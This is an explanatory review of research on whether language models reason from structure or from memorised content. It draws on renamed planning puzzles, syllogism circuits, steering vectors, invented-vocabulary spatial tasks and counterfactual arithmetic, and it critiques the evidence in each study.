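cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a similarity of 0. Two random vectors of 5,000 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero. But activations are far from random, so a similarity means little unless it is compared with the similarity between unrelated concepts.

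A similarity also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answers change. In steering, they add a vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Almost any large disturbance will change some answers, so a steering experiment needs a control, such as a random vector or the right vectors attached to the wrong words.

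### How a reasoning model picks up new names

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* applies these methods to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it solves Mystery Blocksworld. The researchers took 300 puzzles with four blocks and wrote each in 15 naming schemes, in which "pick up" might become "attack", "illuminate" or "plant". With the ordinary names, QwQ-32B solved 96% and used about 3,600 tokens on average. With the scheme that changes "pick up" to "attack", it solved about a third and used about 16,000 tokens.

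The researchers extracted a vector for each action in four steps:

1. Every 200 tokens in the chains of thought, find the mentions of the action in the last 100 tokens.
2. Average the activation vectors at those mentions.
3. Subtract the average for all the actions, which leaves what distinguishes this one.
4. Average the results over the naming schemes.

The fourth step combines the vectors for "attack", "illuminate" and "plant". The parts specific to each word should mostly cancel, leaving a vector closer to the meaning "pick up a block".

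As the model reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more alike. The similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to chain them. By then, the vectors in the deeper layers clustered by action, whatever the action was called. Vectors from the ordinary version also moved toward this shared pattern, so the model seems to build puzzle-specific meanings even when the names are helpful.

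Meanwhile, the vectors for different actions grew less alike. The researchers take this as a sign that the model actively separates them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the vectors for the four actions add up to zero after the third step. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average similarity between different actions must fall below zero as the similarity between matching actions rises.

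The base model from which QwQ-32B was trained showed nearly the same convergence when it was given QwQ-32B's chains of thought. The ability to adapt to new names therefore seems to come from pre-training. The reasoning model adds a tendency to write enough text for the adaptation to happen.

### Testing whether the vectors matter

If the late vectors represent the puzzle better, supplying them early should help. The researchers collected vectors at token 7,000 from 40 solved puzzles. On 100 other puzzles, they blended these vectors into the model's activations between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, keeping each activation's original length. The table shows the change in accuracy. The vectors are averaged over the naming schemes in every row except the last.

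| Result | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best naming scheme, best of four layers | +11 points |
| Average of 14 schemes, best of four layers for each | +4 points |
| Average of 14 schemes, layer 20 | +1.8 points |
| Average of 14 schemes, layer 40 | +1.4 points |
| Random vectors, layer 20 | −0.4 points |

The first two rows overstate the gain because the best layer was chosen after the results were known. With a fixed layer, the average gain was small. The researchers tested two kinds of vector at four layers, and all eight averages were positive. Three were statistically significant on their own, but none of them would pass a standard correction for making eight tests.

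In the early layers, even random control vectors raised accuracy, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words. In a smaller exploratory run, the researchers gave each action the vector of a different action. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry meaning, but from layer 30 on it raised accuracy about as much as the correct vectors did. The gain at layer 20 is therefore better evidence that the vectors carry meaning than the gain at layer 40.

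Subtracting the vectors had a clearer effect. Subtracting them between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched vectors did, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

In a patching test, the researchers completely replaced the activations for the action and state words with the shared vectors. The model did better with correctly matched vectors than with shuffled ones. But it was still reasonably accurate when every action received the same vector, so it must have been able to recover the meanings from elsewhere in the text.

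These experiments support the idea that the adapted vectors help with the puzzle, but the measured effects are small compared with the 63-point gap between ordinary names and "attack". The interventions were crude and covered only a small part of each chain of thought, so they may understate how much the model depends on its adapted representations.

### The choice of replacement words

The choice of names made a much larger difference than steering. The table shows QwQ-32B's accuracy without steering for ten of the schemes, including some of the five that the researchers added later.

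| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Kind of words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | Random strings | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | Unconnected | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | Unconnected | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | Unconnected | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | Invented words | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | Cooking | 27% |
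| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | Law | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | Handling objects | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | Gardening | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | Reversible actions | 5% |

The researchers conclude that words that belong together are harder to reinterpret. With gardening terms, for example, the model has to set aside rules such as planting before harvesting. Most of the table fits this explanation, but the cooking terms are just as coherent, and the model did about as well with them as with the invented words. "Connect" and "disconnect" are reasonable names for stacking and unstacking, yet that scheme was one of the two hardest. With only one or two vocabularies of each kind, it is difficult to tell which property of the words caused the trouble.

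The "release" scheme calls picking up a block "release" and putting one down "grasp", and it describes a block on the table as "floating". These names contradict the real meanings, which makes this an anti-sense version in the strict sense, while most Mystery Blocksworld names are merely unrelated to blocks. Its score is 7%, 22 points below the score for invented words. One would expect a lower score if remembered meanings interfere with reasoning.

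The random strings would give a very different estimate because QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle behind them. It used only about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect its training data included some version of the disguised puzzle.

Random strings and invented words are both nonsense, but their scores differ by 36 points. The misleading words in the standard "attack" version were 32 points harder than the random strings but 4 points easier than the invented words. For o1-preview, random strings had been harder than the misleading words, though the prompt format also differed. Comparing one anti-sense vocabulary with one nonsense vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of how the two kinds differ in general. Researchers need several vocabularies of each kind, and should check whether the model has recognised the original problem.

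### Validity and plausibility

Researchers can study interference from belief more directly with logic problems, because a model can judge both whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared how ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, represent the two judgments. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises, and 1,056 separate statements for the models to call true or false.

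For each layer, they took the activations just before the model answered and calculated

validity vector = average when the model answers "valid" − average when it answers "invalid"

The plausibility vector comes from the same calculation, applied to "true" and "false". Both vectors use the model's own answers, correct or not, because the aim is to find what the model treats as valid or true.

In the late layers, where these two vectors could reliably change the answers, they pointed in similar directions. Their average similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models that the paper discusses most. As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues made vectors for whether one category is broader than another, using the same vocabulary as the syllogisms, and for whether a request is harmless. The control vectors' similarity to the validity vector was only between −0.17 and 0.13.

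The causal test applied each vector to the other judgment. Adding the plausibility vector while the model judged an argument's validity could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity vector could change judgments of truth in the same way. In nine of the ten models, these interventions flipped more than three quarters of the answers when applied at the most effective layer.

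This fits the idea that the models partly confuse validity with truth. A simpler possible explanation is that the vectors share a general direction for approval, since "true" and "valid" are both approving answers and the vectors come from the point just before the model answers. The second control is some evidence against this, because "harmless" is also approving, although it describes a request rather than a claim.

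Better evidence comes from a comparison across models and prompts, in which the content effect was usually larger when the two vectors were more alike. A rise of 0.1 in similarity went with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the content effect (95% confidence interval 1 to 10). Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, however, because writing out a chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity of the vectors. Perhaps the written steps let a model reach the right verdict before the confusion can affect it. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this open because they examined only the moment before the answer.

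They suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. Training on such text would do little to teach a model the difference.

### A circuit for simple syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced how a model completes a syllogism step by step. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeded if it assigned a higher probability to C than to B.

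The main components they studied were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To find the important ones, they changed a premise so that the conclusion no longer followed, then restored the original activity of one component at a time to see which brought the right answer back. The results suggested this sequence:

- Early heads favour B, because the text so far resembles the first premise, "All A are B".
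- Other heads detect that B has appeared twice.
- One head in the middle of the network uses this information to suppress B.
- Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.

When Kim and colleagues then switched off this circuit, performance on the letter problems collapsed. It recovered fully when they left only the circuit running. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters.

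With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was enough to restore much of the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". In another test, the researchers changed only the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". The change made no difference on average with letters, but with words it weakened the model's preference for the right answer. This effect varied widely between items. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying knowledge about the words interfere with the circuit.

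The circuit ignores content, but it also does little logic. It suppresses the repeated term, which gives the right answer here because the repeated term is always the wrong one. It would presumably also complete "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with C, although nothing follows from those premises. The task contained only valid forms, so it could not test for this error. Even among 15 valid forms, GPT-2 Medium reached 60% on only four, and on several it nearly always chose the wrong term. A model can therefore score well on a nonsense version by using a shortcut based on how the words are arranged.

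Similar patterns appeared in two Pythia models and in Llama 3.2 1B, a model from 2024. Llama correctly answered all the letter problems, 81% of the problems with true premises, and 70% of the problems with false premises. The larger versions of GPT-2 also showed the suppression, but it involved more heads.

Responding to content is not always a fault. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday questions to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, they had to say whether a drink or dish on the table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. People answered correctly 79% of the time about coffee but less than 1% about stew. The models made similar mistakes.

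Studdiford and Lupyan then sorted the attention heads of Gemma 4 12B by what they responded to. Some reacted more when a relation changed, such as "north of" to "south of". Others, the content-sensitive heads, reacted more when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting to a mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the others did, and it also lowered accuracy more in the 15 models tested. Content-sensitive heads seem to help models answer everyday questions, even though they also produce some of the errors.

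### Steering against the content effect

If belief and logic overlap inside a model, it may be possible to separate them. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation during judgments of truth from the average during judgments of validity, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. For Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 percentage points to 7, meaning that its mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

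The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.5% to 96.7%. It gives the same final figure for that model with a chain of thought, so one of the two may be a copying error. The researchers also picked the layer that gave the best combination of accuracy and low bias, so the method might do less well on new arguments.

Valentino and colleagues built their steering vector from correct and incorrect answers on 2,400 training arguments and tested it on another 2,400. The table shows the best result for each of four models. The content effect is scored from 0 to 100 with the group's older formula.

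| Model | Accuracy before | After | Content effect before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |

No strength of steering improved the last model or Qwen 2.5 3B, apparently because the vector largely shifts a model's threshold for answering "valid", not its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Steering in one direction generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the other raised it on invalid ones.

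Valentino and colleagues therefore made the steering direction depend on the argument. Their program finds the training arguments whose activations are most similar to those for the new one, then steers the model toward the label, valid or invalid, that most of them have. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose to 92.6% and its content effect fell to 4.0. But the program has already used labeled examples to classify the argument before it steers the model. The result shows that the activations contain good information about validity that the model fails to use, but it is weaker evidence that steering has improved the model's own reasoning.

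A similar doubt applies to the most dramatic results. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) in effect create a nonsense version inside the model. They trained small networks to predict the activations for an argument about X and Y from those for the same argument about flowers and water, then blended the prediction into the model's activations. Their main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between conflict items and the rest. Averaged over six models, it rose from 58 to 97 out of 100.

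The steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate on arguments in words than the unsteered models were on the versions with letters. If steering had only removed the content, accuracy should at best have matched that on the letter versions. The extra accuracy probably came from the training, which used as targets only letter arguments that the model had judged correctly. The training also pushed the predictions for valid and invalid arguments apart, so the small networks could have learned to recognise validity themselves.

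The models learned something that carries over between languages. Maraia and colleagues trained them only on English, but the average score rose from 48 to 86 in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

Steering can also hurt performance on other tasks. It lowered the models' scores on exam questions, more in factual subjects such as geography than in formal ones such as logic. When Valentino and colleagues applied their syllogism vectors to a different set of deductions, Llama 3.2 1B gained 4 points and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 3, but Gemma 2 9B lost 10.

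Attempts to steer toward correct reasoning in general have been less successful. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) used 256 problems to test directions associated with correct reasoning. Changing the number of steered attention heads or the sign of the direction did not consistently improve results. One method that steered all 22 selected heads improved three outcomes and worsened seven.

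## Other reasons why accuracy falls or holds

Besides keeping the model from relying on memory, changing a problem's words can give it more to learn, introduce new associations or alter the right answer. Each of these effects can change a score, and researchers need different comparisons to detect them.

### Learning the new words

*DecompSR* consists of puzzles about objects on a grid. If XAM is to the right of XDB and XFO is above XAM, then XFO is to the upper right of XDB. This puzzle has two steps because the solver must combine two statements. The puzzle has eight possible answers, so a guess is right about one time in eight.

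The nonsense version replaces the direction words with invented ones. For example, "XU is to the absol voure of XJX" means that XU is to the lower right of XJX. The prompt has five worked examples, each with its story in both the invented words and English, and the model has to work out the vocabulary by comparing the two versions.

| Steps | GPT-4o: English | Nonsense | o4-mini: English | Nonsense | o4-mini's nonsense score as a share of its English score |
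|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% | 46% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% | 50% |
| 20 | 15% | 15% | 36% | 20% | 56% |

One-step puzzles require almost no inference. The model only has to know what the direction words mean and sometimes reverse the relation, yet GPT-4o lost 62 points on them and o4-mini lost 48. The paper concludes from the longer puzzles that GPT-4o cannot combine the new words systematically. But a model can't combine words it doesn't know, so the results on longer puzzles are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o can follow a chain of statements.

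The last column suggests that o4-mini struggled mostly with the vocabulary. If it had misread about half of the statements at random, it would have scored about 22% on two-step puzzles (0.83 × 0.51²) and close to chance on five-step puzzles. Instead it kept about half of its English score at every length up to 20 steps. For each puzzle, o4-mini seems to have either worked out the vocabulary or failed to, and when it succeeded, it chained the statements about as well as it did in English. Other patterns of error could produce similar figures, and the nonsense scores come from a single run of 200 puzzles per length.

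Three of the 25 sentence pairs in the published prompt contradict the others, which also makes the vocabulary of eight invented words, two for each of the four basic directions, harder to learn than it should be. "Voure" means "right" in five sentences, but in another it translates a position at six o'clock, which is below. A careful reader could treat the odd pairs as mistakes, but they may account for some of the lost accuracy.

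The remedy is to test the vocabulary separately. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks with changed rules. One task was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 35 + 46 makes 82. A separate prompt asked the model which number follows a given one. If the model puts 10 after 8, its wrong sums must have some cause other than misunderstanding what base 9 is.

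GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the changed rules. For addition problems, providing up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it in bases 9, 11 and 16. The four models tested also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. This suggests that accuracy depended on practice during training as well as on understanding the instructions.

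A comprehension check does not make two versions of a task equally hard. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit. They also asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A model that recalls the melody in its usual key and then transposes it, as many musicians would, needs two steps instead of one. Difficulty can therefore differ between items matched one to one, as well as between unmatched question sets like CofCA's.

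### Tokens and length

Invented words usually break into more tokens than familiar ones, which makes the text longer and might make it harder to process. This seems to have been a minor problem in *DecompSR*, which also replaced the names of objects with codes, common first names, British cities or invented words. Changing these names, whose meaning doesn't matter, had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-4o or o4-mini, whereas invented direction words lowered accuracy a great deal.

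The translated versions of the puzzles point the same way. On one-step puzzles, the average Hindi prompt had 25% more tokens than the English one, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 99% to 96%. The Swedish prompt had just 9% more tokens, but accuracy fell to 82%. Token count alone cannot explain this order. (It also doesn't settle the matter for nonsense, because the paper gives no token counts for that version.)

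Length can still matter in other tasks. Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, in *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (2024), asked models to combine two sets, for example by listing the members that appear in both. Claude Haiku's accuracy with four-member sets depended heavily on what the members looked like:

| Members | One character each | Four characters each |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 93.5% | 63.5% |
| Words or letters | 84.1% | 93.8% |

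Accuracy fell as numbers got longer but rose as words got longer. Rarity could explain some of the rise, since short strings in a word list are often obscure, so Akhbari and colleagues sorted the words into bands by how often they occur in books. Within the eight bands they could compare, scores were between 2 and 17 points higher on sets of five-letter words than on sets of three-letter words. There is evidently no simple rule for correcting a score for length afterwards.

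It's better to match replacements to the original words as far as possible in advance, so that a five-letter noun that takes two tokens gets a five-letter replacement that also takes two. Another useful control replaces only words that have no bearing on the answer, such as the names of *DecompSR*'s objects. A fall in accuracy in that condition would show how much harm the replacement strings do by themselves.

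### Replacement words that mislead

Familiar words avoid the problem of strange strings, but they have associations of their own. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple addition in *Semantic Deception*. Each prompt gave a dictionary that replaced the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with other symbols, then a sum in the new notation.

One prompt used words and a comma in place of digits and symbols, so that the sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". For example, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. The correct answer is 40896, but the wording makes "Paris" tempting.

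The same five sums appeared in five kinds of disguise, and each model attempted each disguised sum ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Unconnected words | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Words that form a statement | 82 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Words that ask for a longer text | 60 | 60 | 94 | 100 |
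| Words that ask for a one-word answer | 40 | 40 | 88 | 94 |

The meaningless strings caused almost no trouble. GPT-4o could evidently use invented symbols when it had a dictionary, which supports the view that its difficulty in *DecompSR* came from having to learn the words from examples. However, the two tasks are too different to compare exactly.

GPT-4o lost more than half of its accuracy between the first row and the last, but it never answered "Paris" or anything like it. It always attempted the sum and got it wrong. R1, a reasoning model, answered the disguised question 10% of the time and reached no answer 16% of the time. So misleading words can disturb a calculation even when the model has understood what to do. (GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows. This is possible but unlikely, so there may be a copying error in the published table.)

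The result in the last row may also be due to the instruction to answer in one word, which some of the disguised questions contain. A model that follows this instruction will not write out the addition, which GPT-4o may need to do because it doesn't reason privately before answering. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases could affect the results. Scrambling the words of each question would remove the question but keep the vocabulary, provided the dictionary was changed so that the words still encoded the same sum. Adding a real request for a one-word answer to the version with meaningless strings would measure the effect of the instruction.

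o1 answered 247 of 250 prompts correctly, including 47 of the 50 most misleading ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that language models have no genuine ability to reason. The paper also suggests that a chain of thought may make models more likely to fall for the disguised question, because only the two reasoning models ever answered it. o1 did so three times.

*SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* has a tighter comparison because it rearranges words instead of replacing them. It starts with two sets, such as one of mammals and one of vehicles, and swaps half of their members so that each set contains both. It also draws sets at random from the same vocabulary. The table shows Claude Haiku's accuracy.

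| Operation | One category per set | Random words | Half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union (members of either set) | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| Intersection (members of both) | 91% | 87% | 50% |
| All four operations | 92% | 81% | 72% |

The swapped sets contain the same words as the unswapped ones, so length, frequency and tokenisation can't explain the 41-point fall in the second row. The two sets in each problem rarely share a word, so the correct intersection is usually empty, but after the swap they contain words with similar meanings. In one printed example, the first set contains "nan" and "grandpa" and the second contains "granny" and "gramps". A model that compares meanings instead of words would find a match. This would also explain why accuracy on union fell so little, since listing every member works whatever the words mean.

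Akhbari and colleagues ran this experiment only on Claude Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the size of the effect may be very different in current systems. The design is still useful because it includes a random-word condition. Random words lowered accuracy by 11 points relative to sorted sets, and the misleading arrangement lowered it by another 9. Without the random words, all 20 points would have seemed to come from misleading associations, although about half came from losing a helpful arrangement.

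### Nonsense that makes sense

A strange sentence may have less effect than intended if a model finds a way to interpret it. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five collections of implausible or meaningless English and asked people to rate each from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense). Two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, then wrote a short context for each sentence, and the people rated the sentence again in that context.

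People judged only 45.5% of the sentences to be pure nonsense without context, and 24.5% with it. With context, the average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.4. Both raters first gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score, but raised it to 6 after reading that flashes of lightning made the figures in a painting seem to run. The percentages are rough because raters often disagreed (the correlation was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement).

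One of the five collections, CConS, tests whether models can accept unusual sizes, with sentences such as "A plane entered a car." For these, the models often proposed art installations or children's toys. Someone who pictures a toy plane can use ordinary knowledge about toys to agree that the plane is smaller than the car, so the item only appears to be a conflict item. A steady score on items like this would be weak evidence that a model can reason against what it knows.

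The same habit can also produce errors. Suppose the next question is whether the plane could carry 200 passengers. The expected answer might be yes, on the assumption that it is an ordinary plane in a gigantic car, while a model that assumed a toy plane would answer no. The model's inference is sensible, but it rests on a different assumption about the situation.

Olsen and Padó studied odd combinations of real words, so their percentages don't apply to items with invented words such as "grud" and "abme". Invented words can also hint at their meanings. One of *DecompSR*'s two words for "right" is "writent", which begins with the sound of "right". This is presumably an accident of the random generator, but it could help a model guess the meaning of that word and not the others.

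Researchers could check for such readings by asking people or a separate model to paraphrase the premises before seeing the question. If several paraphrases mention toys or metaphors, the item needs a sentence that rules out those readings. For invented words, the remedy is to reassign their meanings for each model run, so that "writent" means "left" or "above" as often as "right".

### Changing the words back

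A steady score can be misleading if a model translates the new words back into the old ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised a logic problem with nine premises about dogs, along with its answer. The test replaces "dogs" with "headphones", which makes the premises false. The model could recognise the structure, change "headphones" back to "dogs" and recall the answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that this may partly explain why models did fairly well on their altered logic problems.

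This matters for the condition that Yu and Zhou use to define a reasoner that ignores names. Write T for the renaming, T⁻¹ for its reversal and M(q) for the answer that a system has stored for question q. If the system undoes the renaming and then looks up the answer, its response to the renamed question is

M(T⁻¹(T(q))) = M(q)

The two responses agree on every question, as they would for a system that works everything out from the premises. If the answer is a name, the system has to rename it too. Equal scores are therefore a necessary but not sufficient sign of reasoning from structure.

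Whether changing the words back to the originals counts as reasoning depends on what the model does next. Finding the correspondence already requires some inference, because the model has to notice which new term plays the role of which old one. But if it then recalls the answer to that particular problem, it has recognised the problem rather than used the premises to reach the conclusion. Recognising a problem is a useful ability, but not the one that most of these tests aim to measure.

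If a model recalls a method rather than a stored solution, the case for calling this reasoning is much stronger. A student who sees that a puzzle about pipes and tanks can be written as a pair of equations, and solves them, is certainly reasoning. Much of human problem-solving consists of turning unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recognition of disguised planning domains is closer to this, since the particular problems were new and it could not have stored their solutions.

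New problems are the most direct control for recalled answers. If no one has published the dog problem, a model that restores the word "dogs" gains familiar vocabulary and perhaps a familiar method, but it has no published answer to recall. Another control is to change the renamed problem slightly, for example by adding a "not" that reverses the conclusion, so that a model that recalls the original answer will be wrong.

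Wu and colleagues also distinguish renaming from changes that affect how the task works. Relabelling digits cannot turn addition in base 9 into addition in base 10. A model can convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert the result back, but that takes calculation, which is part of what the test is meant to measure. In a drawing task, models had to write code for an upside-down or rotated picture. Wu and colleagues used the prompt to ban the equivalent shortcut, which was to draw the object normally and then call a ready-made rotation function.

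Reasoning and recall can also occur together. As the numbers in the addition task got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which suggests that memory helped. But across tasks, the models that did better under ordinary rules usually did better under changed ones, so part of their skill transferred. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

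### When knowledge should change the answer

So far, the formal answer has been right, and any influence of knowledge has been a mistake. *Rulebreakers Challenge* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024) collects cases where most people would say that the formal answer is wrong and that knowledge should influence the answer. In one, the premises are "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm", and the conclusion is "Anne is not in Sweden".

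Write S for "Anne is in Sweden" and T for "Anne is in Stockholm". The argument has the form

S → ¬T, T ∴ ¬S

which is valid in standard logic. But anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will add the premise T → S. From T it then follows that S is true, and from S and the first premise it follows that T is false. The premises contradict each other once the geography is included. Formally, the conclusion still follows, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A sensible person would instead reject the premise that being in Sweden rules out being in Stockholm.

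In a second form, the premises are that Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden and that she is not in Sweden, and the conclusion is that she is in Stockholm. Chan and colleagues generated 12,800 arguments of these two kinds, about capital cities or about categories such as trumpets and brass instruments. Each argument has a counterpart with a different country or category. If Germany replaces Sweden, the first argument becomes reasonable, since someone in Stockholm is not in Germany.

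A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the strange argument and accepts its counterpart, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers tested six open models after removing cities that some of the models could not locate. Only Llama 3 8B scored above 60%, and two models did no better than guessing. All six did well on the reasonable arguments and lost most of their points by accepting the strange ones. *RULEBREAKERS*, the later conference version, tests seven models and also reports mediocre accuracy for most of them.

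These errors are the reverse of the Plymouth students' belief bias. This test requires a model to reject a formally valid argument because of what it knows, so a model that followed the form and ignored the content would score zero, though it would get a perfect score on an anti-sense test.

The wording of the question makes the answer key debatable. Some prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion or whether it can be "deduced" from them. A logician would say yes. Chan and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a conclusion follows if a typical reader of the premises would think it probably true. That standard is reasonable for everyday conversation, but the prompts didn't tell the models which one applied.

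The low scores also don't prove that the models applied formal rules. A model that accepts every argument would accept both the reasonable and the strange ones. There was some sign that the models distinguished between the two, since they were generally less confident when they accepted the strange arguments. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding invalid arguments about the same cities, which a model that applies formal rules would reject but a model that tends to accept everything would not.

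Replacing the names with nonsense removes a fact that the answer depended on, as with the missing premise about mammals, so a careful reader should answer differently. If Anne is in Dax, and being in Qrv means not being in Dax, it follows that she is not in Qrv. No one knows whether Dax is in Qrv, so the reader has no reason to reject that conclusion. A person who answers both versions sensibly would say no about Sweden and yes about Qrv, and an automatic comparison would count the two answers as inconsistent.

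Researchers need to decide beforehand whether the model may use outside knowledge, and tell it. "Assume that the premises are true and use no other information" calls for the formal answer, while "Would a reasonable person conclude this?" calls for an answer that also draws on background knowledge. Using both prompts on the same items would be more informative than using either alone, because a good reasoner should be able to switch between them.

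### Designs that avoid some of these problems

*LINGOLY-TOO* (2025) uses puzzles from a linguistics competition for school students. The solver sees words or sentences from a little-known language with their translations, works out the rules and translates something new. Experts wrote rules for respelling each puzzle while keeping the patterns needed to solve it. If a language forms its plural by doubling the first syllable, as in the made-up pair "tamo" and "tatamo", a good respelling might be "dilu" and "didilu", because two unrelated random strings would destroy the rule.

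This design controls well for the difficulty of learning new words. Most solvers don't know the original language, so they have to learn its vocabulary from examples in both versions, whereas in *DecompSR* only the nonsense version requires this. A fall in accuracy after respelling is therefore more likely to mean that the solver was relying on knowledge of the real language. The fall could still come partly from how the new spellings break into tokens, so it's useful to respell each puzzle in several ways and compare the results.

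Another approach changes the model's training instead of the question. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) introduced misleading fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on equations that follow deliberately wrong rules of arithmetic, then test whether it applies those rules to word problems in ordinary English. The models tended to apply them, which suggests that they connect a story about buying apples with the operation they practised as bare equations.

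The word problems contain no strange words, and the model doesn't have to keep track of a dictionary or an unfamiliar definition. It also can't succeed by changing the problem back into a familiar one, because the familiar answer is now wrong. The method has a different weakness, because fine-tuning alters the system under test. The method can show that a model can apply a rule across different kinds of text, but not how often the original model relied on memory instead when answering ordinary questions.
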